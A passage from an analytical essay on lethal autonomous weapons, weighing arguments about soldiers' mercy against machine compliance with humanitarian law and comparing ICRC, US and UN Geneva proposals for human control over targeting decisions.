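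The legal argument also has a gap, because Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians, while the argument from mercy is mainly about enemy soldiers. Lieblich extends the duty to soldiers by arguing that armies may kill them because they are presumed to be a threat, so someone should still judge whether a given soldier is one. But Lieblich acknowledges that the law has traditionally treated a soldier's status as enough to make him a lawful target. The duty to exercise discretion is therefore easier to defend when it protects civilians near a target than when it protects a soldier who seems to pose no threat.

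### The case against relying on mercy

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor and co-author of *Beyond the Ban* with Lena Trabucco, gives the fullest reply in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He agrees that soldiers may spare a lawful target, but calls this an ethical choice that has no bearing on whether they comply with the law. Few people in a modern war get to make that choice, because a bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't see anyone's face and a drone operator sees little more than moving smudges.

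When soldiers do see their targets, they may feel anger as well as pity. Heller argues that anyone who counts the lives saved by compassion must also count the civilians whom soldiers kill on purpose, and he expects those deaths to far outnumber the lives saved. A machine feels neither anger nor pity, so by his reasoning, removing people from the decision would save lives overall.

Heller also questions whether sparing an enemy is always good. In another of Walzer's stories, set at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German wandering in the open, enjoying the spring weather, and decided to frighten him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the German could now tell his comrades where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man might later have killed prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often refused to shoot would lose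 the war, which would be bad if it was defending its country against an aggressor.

The sergeant identified a real drawback to sparing the German. The speculation about what the German would do later is weaker, because he might equally have deserted or surrendered the next week. Heller writes that an enemy left alive will go on to kill, but also that soldiers cannot know what the man they spare will do. The second claim is safer, and it doesn't favour either side. Mercy could lose the war only if it were common, and Heller thinks it is rare.

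A further difficulty is that a soldier ordered to fire may be punished for refusing, even though IHL would have allowed the army to hold back. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the formal ability to refuse is enough. Courts hold soldiers responsible for war crimes despite pressure from superiors and comrades, so the law treats them as able to choose. But a commander who decides whether to launch an autonomous weapon can choose too, and Heller points out that a person has decided to kill even when a machine picks the target. Unlike Orwell, the commander has not seen the man who will die. The argument from choice therefore works only if the person who chooses can see the particular target and still has time to stop.

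In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) later limits the conclusion drawn from human agency. The chapter restates the objection that nobody can revise the decision to kill once an autonomous weapon is on its way, but finds that this does not make the weapon morally repugnant. It places more weight on how unpredictable such weapons are. Mercy hardly matters when the target is an incoming missile, and the chapter suggests that armies may mostly build autonomous weapons to attack missiles, tanks or submarines, since recognizing a lawful human target is so difficult.

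### Comparing lives spared and lives saved

In a later exchange, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2025) proposes that a state be allowed to use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon follows the law there at least as well as soldiers do. Heller expects weapons to pass this test fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a city. The test measures compliance, so people the weapon kills lawfully don't count against it. Heller concedes that IHL authorizes as much violence as it restrains, but defends it as the best restraint available short of giving up war.

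That concession supports the opposing argument. If 80% of the deaths in a war are lawful, perfect compliance can prevent at most the remaining 20%. A weapon could pass the test and still increase the total number of deaths. Suppose human soldiers encounter 1,000 lawful targets, spare 50 of them and wrongly kill 80 civilians. A machine in their place spares none of the targets and wrongly kills 30 civilians. It kills 50 fewer civilians and 50 more enemy soldiers than the human soldiers would.

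Let *s* be the number of lawful targets whom soldiers would have spared, *D* the fall in civilian deaths, and *w* the weight given to an enemy soldier's life compared with a civilian's. Counting only these deaths, the machine does better if

*D* > *w* · *s*

In the example, *D* and *s* are both 50, so the machine and the human soldiers tie if the lives count equally (*w* = 1). The machine does better if a soldier's life counts for less. With *w* = 1 and 100 spared targets instead of 50, the human soldiers would do better.

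Shany and Shereshevsky would not decide on this calculation alone, because they also value the choice itself. They accept that a dramatic improvement in compliance could outweigh their objection, but they would require the state to prove the improvement, and they don't specify how large it must be. Heller requires only that the machine do as well as people, so the two sides could disagree about a weapon that was only slightly better than soldiers, even if they agreed about one that was far better.

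### How often soldiers hold back

The published evidence does not give a value for *s*. Heller writes that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it, citing a figure from the Vietnam War. But that figure is the share who shot at the enemy. It includes soldiers who fire in nine fights and spare a man in the tenth, and soldiers who deliberately aim high. The figure suggests that few soldiers refuse to fight, but it does not show how often they let a particular person go. Walzer's stories show that soldiers sometimes do, but writers remember these stories because they are unusual.

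Evidence about civilians is somewhat better, though Heller takes it from other writers' estimates. One estimate is that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another is that it caused 50% in Afghanistan. Compassion can't prevent these deaths, because the soldier believes the victim is an enemy. The gap between the estimates shows they are rough, but even the lower one supports Heller's view that accuracy does more to protect civilians than mercy does. A sensor that can tell a farmer's hoe from a rifle could also warn a soldier, though, so improving accuracy doesn't necessarily require removing the soldier.

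Heller cites the Early Warning Project, which listed 20 conflicts in late 2023 in which more than 1,000 civilians a year were being deliberately killed. That amounts to over 20,000 deaths a year, and Heller infers that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. The inference may be right, but a count of deaths can't establish it, because it doesn't include the orders that soldiers refused.

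Not all these killings come from anger or fear, either. According to Tamkin's *Deep Dive*, Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* is concerned with systematic killing, which it associates with some of history's darkest episodes. If a government plans a massacre, calmer soldiers will not prevent it, and the government has no reason to buy weapons that would.

Heller replies that engineers could lock the ban on attacking civilians into a weapon so that no commander could override it. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, proposed that changing the permanent legal rules should require keys from two people. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, also ask whether a machine should refuse orders that are clearly unlawful, or even immoral. Such a lock would stop a single officer acting in rage, which an ordinary rifle cannot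 do. It is weaker against a state that controls both keys. A government needs hundreds of soldiers to obey an order to shoot a crowd, but with autonomous weapons it might need only two officials.

Laboratory research on judgment gives Heller firmer support by showing that stress, fatigue and bias distort decisions, although no experiment can reproduce the fear of death. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that soldiers are flawed, and argue that the law was written for flawed people. They object that Heller compares real soldiers with imagined machines. Heller's figure of nearly 95% certainty in recognizing weapons came from a company's promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as malls and hotels. Heller agrees that such claims need scepticism, and describes the superiority of machines as a prediction that could be wrong.

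### Programming a weapon to hold back

A machine does not have to attack whenever the law permits it. Arkin's governor, for example, holds fire unless its rules of engagement require an attack. Armies, too, sometimes have reasons to give soldiers orders stricter than the law, as General McChrystal did in Afghanistan.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument from the structure of the law. They see few signs that states plan to build one, and they warn that a machine trained to imitate soldiers might also learn their cruelty. They are less sure how such a weapon would affect their argument from choice, since programmers would have scripted its restraint as well.

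Programmed restraint can save many lives by forbidding a robot to fire in more situations, but it removes the kind of choice Orwell had. When the law permits an attack, a soldier may shoot or hold fire. Arkin's program instead determines, in every situation, either that the robot must fire or that it must not.

An army could write a rule for Orwell's case, telling its drones not to fire at anyone who is half-dressed, has both hands occupied and is running. This would have spared the man with the trousers, but not the German at Anzio, who was enjoying the sun. Orwell thought his man was carrying a message to an officer, and an enemy who learned of the rule could send every messenger out half-dressed. The enemy could not have exploited Orwell's mercy in this way because they could not count on it. A language model might hold fire without such a rule, but GPT-4o treated the sympathetic facts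 in the war crimes appeal as legally irrelevant.

Unpredictability alone is not mercy either. A program could use a random number to spare one lawful target in ten. Its targets would have some hope, and nobody could predict whether it would spare a particular one, but few people would call this mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably agree, although they accept a soldier's whim as a reason to hold fire. They must therefore value having a person make the choice, which no program can provide.

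Programmed restraint is best understood as a stricter rule. It answers Heyns's worry about lives lost if it spares at least as many people as soldiers would. It can also be fairer than mercy. Orwell spared someone who seemed similar to himself, and soldiers may find it harder to pity an enemy who looks or prays differently. A rule applies equally to both, and it saves a life just as mercy does. Programmed restraint does not satisfy Lieblich, who wants someone to judge the case when it arises.

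### Leaving a person able to stop the attack

Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their objection to software that only recommends targets, because an officer can still say no. This fits their view that a formal choice is enough, but it does little to protect the person on the target list. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of officers approving as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An officer who spends that time checking coordinates is unlikely to notice anything that might inspire pity.

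A different arrangement would leave room for mercy while limiting cruelty. The weapon would attack only targets that passed its legal checks, and an officer could stop an attack but not order one on a target that had failed them. An angry officer could then refuse to spare anyone but could not add a civilian to the targets. Heller would object that people also overrule machines when the machines are right, and a mistaken veto could let a missile through. The arrangement also fails when jamming cuts the radio link, unless the weapon then holds fire. Even with a working link, it preserves mercy only if the officer has enough time and a clear enough picture to see what the target is doing.

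## Which decisions states and the Red Cross would leave to people

Governments in the international talks on autonomous weapons broadly agree that people must keep some role in attacks. They disagree about which decisions a person must make, and about whether a treaty or each army should settle that.

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to one weapon. Suppose an officer fighting near a town wants to launch a loitering drone, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It can search ten square kilometres for two hours, compare its camera images with a stored profile of military vehicles, and attack without anyone's approval. An enemy tank company is somewhere in the area, along with farm trucks, a bus route, and some pickups that the enemy took from residents to move soldiers.

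### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC argues in its 2025 paper that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, because the rules on attacks call for a person's judgment of the circumstances. The officer near the town must therefore consider the whole area over the full two hours, including foreseeable changes such as the arrival of the evening bus.

Nobody can think through all the possible outcomes of an open-ended search. The Red Cross therefore wants fixed limits that leave few enough outcomes for a person to consider. These limits would make human judgment possible rather than replace it.

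A treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would probably include a drone that keeps learning after launch. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and a supervisor would have to be able to step in and switch them off.

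Permitted targets would be objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A pickup is a military objective only while it is carrying soldiers to the front, and to a sensor it looks like a pickup full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries troops and returns to civilian use before the strike.

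The officer near the town could therefore send the drone after tanks, but not after pickups or soldiers on foot, and not over the bus route. One lawful plan might be to search only a wood behind the town, after checking that nobody lives or shelters there.

The "by nature" test is still a proxy, since a wrecked tank fits the profile as well as a working one. The test also favours an enemy who drives only pickups, which don't fit the profile. The army could still attack the pickups with a remotely piloted drone, so the disadvantage is moderate until jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

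The Red Cross points out that armies already use most autonomous weapons within similar limits, against missiles, radars and warships, usually under human supervision and away from civilians. This shows that the limits are workable for defensive systems. It is weaker evidence that they would work for loitering drones, which the Red Cross lists among the developments eroding this practice.

### What limits on area and time achieve

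Some invented figures show how much such limits can do. Suppose the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank, and each mistake is independent of the others. If *n* civilian vehicles pass through the search area, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.995^*n*

| Limits set before launch | Civilian vehicles | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours over a main road with 60 vehicles an hour | 120 | 45% |
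| 20 minutes over the same road | 20 | 10% |
| 20 minutes over a side road with 6 vehicles an hour | 2 | 1% |

The risk falls from 45% to 1% even though the drone is no better at recognizing tanks. The officer only needs to know how busy the roads are, which is easier to find out than how the software will treat a particular truck. The figures would understate the risk if the bus company's only model looked like a troop carrier, because the drone might then mistake every bus for one.

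The limits also have a drawback, since a drone that searches a side road for only 20 minutes may never find the tanks. Someone still has to decide whether the chance of stopping a tank company justifies a 10% risk, and the law sets no figure for how much risk is acceptable. A treaty could also require a time limit but let the officer choose its length.

### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government said that no single level suits every weapon. It also said that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, even if they don't control it manually.

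The 2023 version of the directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

For the drone near the town, the directive would therefore require some of the same safeguards as the Red Cross, but the commander would set the specific limits. A commander who judged that the attack met the general law could allow the drone two hours over the bus route. Both pickups and soldiers could be targets. Commanders could fit the limits to each battle, including one against an enemy in pickups, but a commander in a hurry might set whatever limits suit the mission.

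This text may not last. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and the government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The American position in Geneva gives some idea of how the text may change. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026) records that at the March session the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith alone would protect an officer who honestly but carelessly believed that the road was empty. Requiring "care" ought to remove that protection, but the phrase doesn't specify how much care is enough.

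### Prohibitions and regulations

Many other states want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, sets out such a scheme. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, those whose workings users cannot effectively understand, and those that could change the conditions under which they apply force. Users of any other autonomous weapon would have to understand it, answer for it, and control when, where and for how long it is used.

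The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva expert group (the GGE on LAWS), turned parts of this into more detailed duties. A person would have to assess whether an attack complied with the law. The draft would also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and the weapon could not significantly change its mission without human involvement. The limit on the number of engagements matters little for a drone that explodes on its first target, but it could stop a swarm of 30 from making 30 attacks when the officer had considered only three.

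By July 2026, negotiators had removed the restriction to objects that are military by nature. The draft still had no ban on targeting people, although the Red Cross wanted both. The draft and the American directive therefore treated several targets alike:

| What the officer wants to use | Red Cross | July 2026 draft | US directive of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that hunts tanks in an empty wood | Allowed for a limited time, with a supervisor | Allowed with human judgment and control | Allowed with "appropriate" human judgment |
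| A drone that hunts requisitioned pickups | Banned | Depends on the general law | Depends on the general law |
| A drone that hunts soldiers on foot | Banned | Depends on the general law | Depends on the general law |
| A drone whose effects nobody can anticipate | Banned | Banned | Should fail testing and review |

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) proposed a finer division, with "if-then" rules that set one of five levels of human control according to the mission, the place and how the weapon works. At the first level, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it, and at the fourth, a person has only a short time to veto the attack. At the fifth, the program attacks without further human involvement. A rule of this kind might require approval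 for every vehicle targeted within five kilometres of a town, but only a chance to veto attacks on the open sea. The officer would no longer have to decide under pressure how much control was "appropriate", but the drafters would have to foresee the important combinations, including places such as refugee camps that a rule about towns would not cover.

### What the Geneva report requires

The expert group decides by consensus and works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result in a session included in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with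 the law, along with measures for exercising them. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's expected effects.

The order of those words was disputed. The July draft used "human judgement and control", but in the new order, a strict reader could apply "human" only to judgment and leave the control to a computer. On the last day of the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to apply the word to both. According to a United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate also preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text clarified that people exercise the control.

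The American and Russian delegations also had clauses deleted on the last day. One required people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Other deleted clauses concerned ethics and a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably. The review clause could have greatly affected the officer near the town. On a strict reading, the drone would have had to send back a picture of each vehicle and wait for an answer, so it could not have attacked once jamming cut the link.

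How much human control the report still requires depends heavily on who interprets it. In a United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia told the later meeting that human control is important but states should choose its form. On that reading, setting the two-hour search on a map before launch could be all the control the report requires.

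The definition of an autonomous weapon leaves room for argument too. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. A drone searching for any tank therefore falls under the definition, while one sent after a column the officer has already picked out seems to fall outside it. But the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and the same drone can do both.

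A review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, says Russia objected to the verb "negotiate" and to the words "prohibitions and restrictions", both of which were removed. The mandate no longer mentions a two-part scheme, though it still allows one.

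### Does a person in the process supply judgment?

All these texts are based on the assumption that a person who takes part in an attack will exercise judgment. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, rightly argues that proportionality depends on values and on interpreting the situation, and concludes that "at least a minimum degree of human control is indispensable". But minimum control may only mean pressing a button, which a person can do without exercising any judgment.

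A person's judgment may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. In another United Nations transcript, from the debate on the definition, a delegation argued that the essential question is who determines the target, because when a person does, the critical judgment has "already been made by the human". But if an officer picks out a tank column at two o'clock and the drone strikes at twenty to three, the crews may have climbed out and surrendered by then. The officer decided carefully, but about a different situation. The time limit in the Red Cross's proposal helps by keeping the interval between decision and strike short.

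A person who watches until the last moment has the opposite problem, too little time. Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones, and each reports a possible target every four minutes. The operator then gets 180 reports an hour and has 20 seconds for each, about as long as Israeli officers reportedly spent on each name from the Lavender database. If properly checking a vehicle and the street around it takes 90 seconds, the operator can check 40 reports an hour, leaving 140 unchecked.

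If the drones need approval to attack, they hold fire on the 140 unexamined vehicles and some tanks escape. If the operator has only a veto, the drones attack all 140, even though a person was in the process throughout. An operator under pressure may also approve targets without looking, out of automation bias, and then requiring approval gives the same result as allowing only a veto. With two drones instead of 12, the operator could examine every report.

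Larry Lewis, the analyst who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, has suggested that involving people more broadly may work better than having a person make the final decision, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship*. The example near the town partly supports this. Before launch, the officer may have an hour, a map, the bus timetable and a lawyer, and can use them to keep the drone off the main road, while the operator has 20 seconds and a small picture. But only the operator can see that a column of refugees has taken the side road because the main one is closed.

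A duty to use human judgment would therefore be more effective if it came with fixed conditions for the person making the judgment. These could include a recent picture of the target, a maximum number of drones for each operator, and a rule that a weapon doesn't fire unless the operator approves. Requiring approval would be dangerous for a ship defending itself against missiles, because it may have only seconds to respond, but it suits a drone searching for vehicles to attack near a town. An army could test whether the conditions work by placing buses among the tanks in an exercise and counting how many attacks on buses the operator stops in time.
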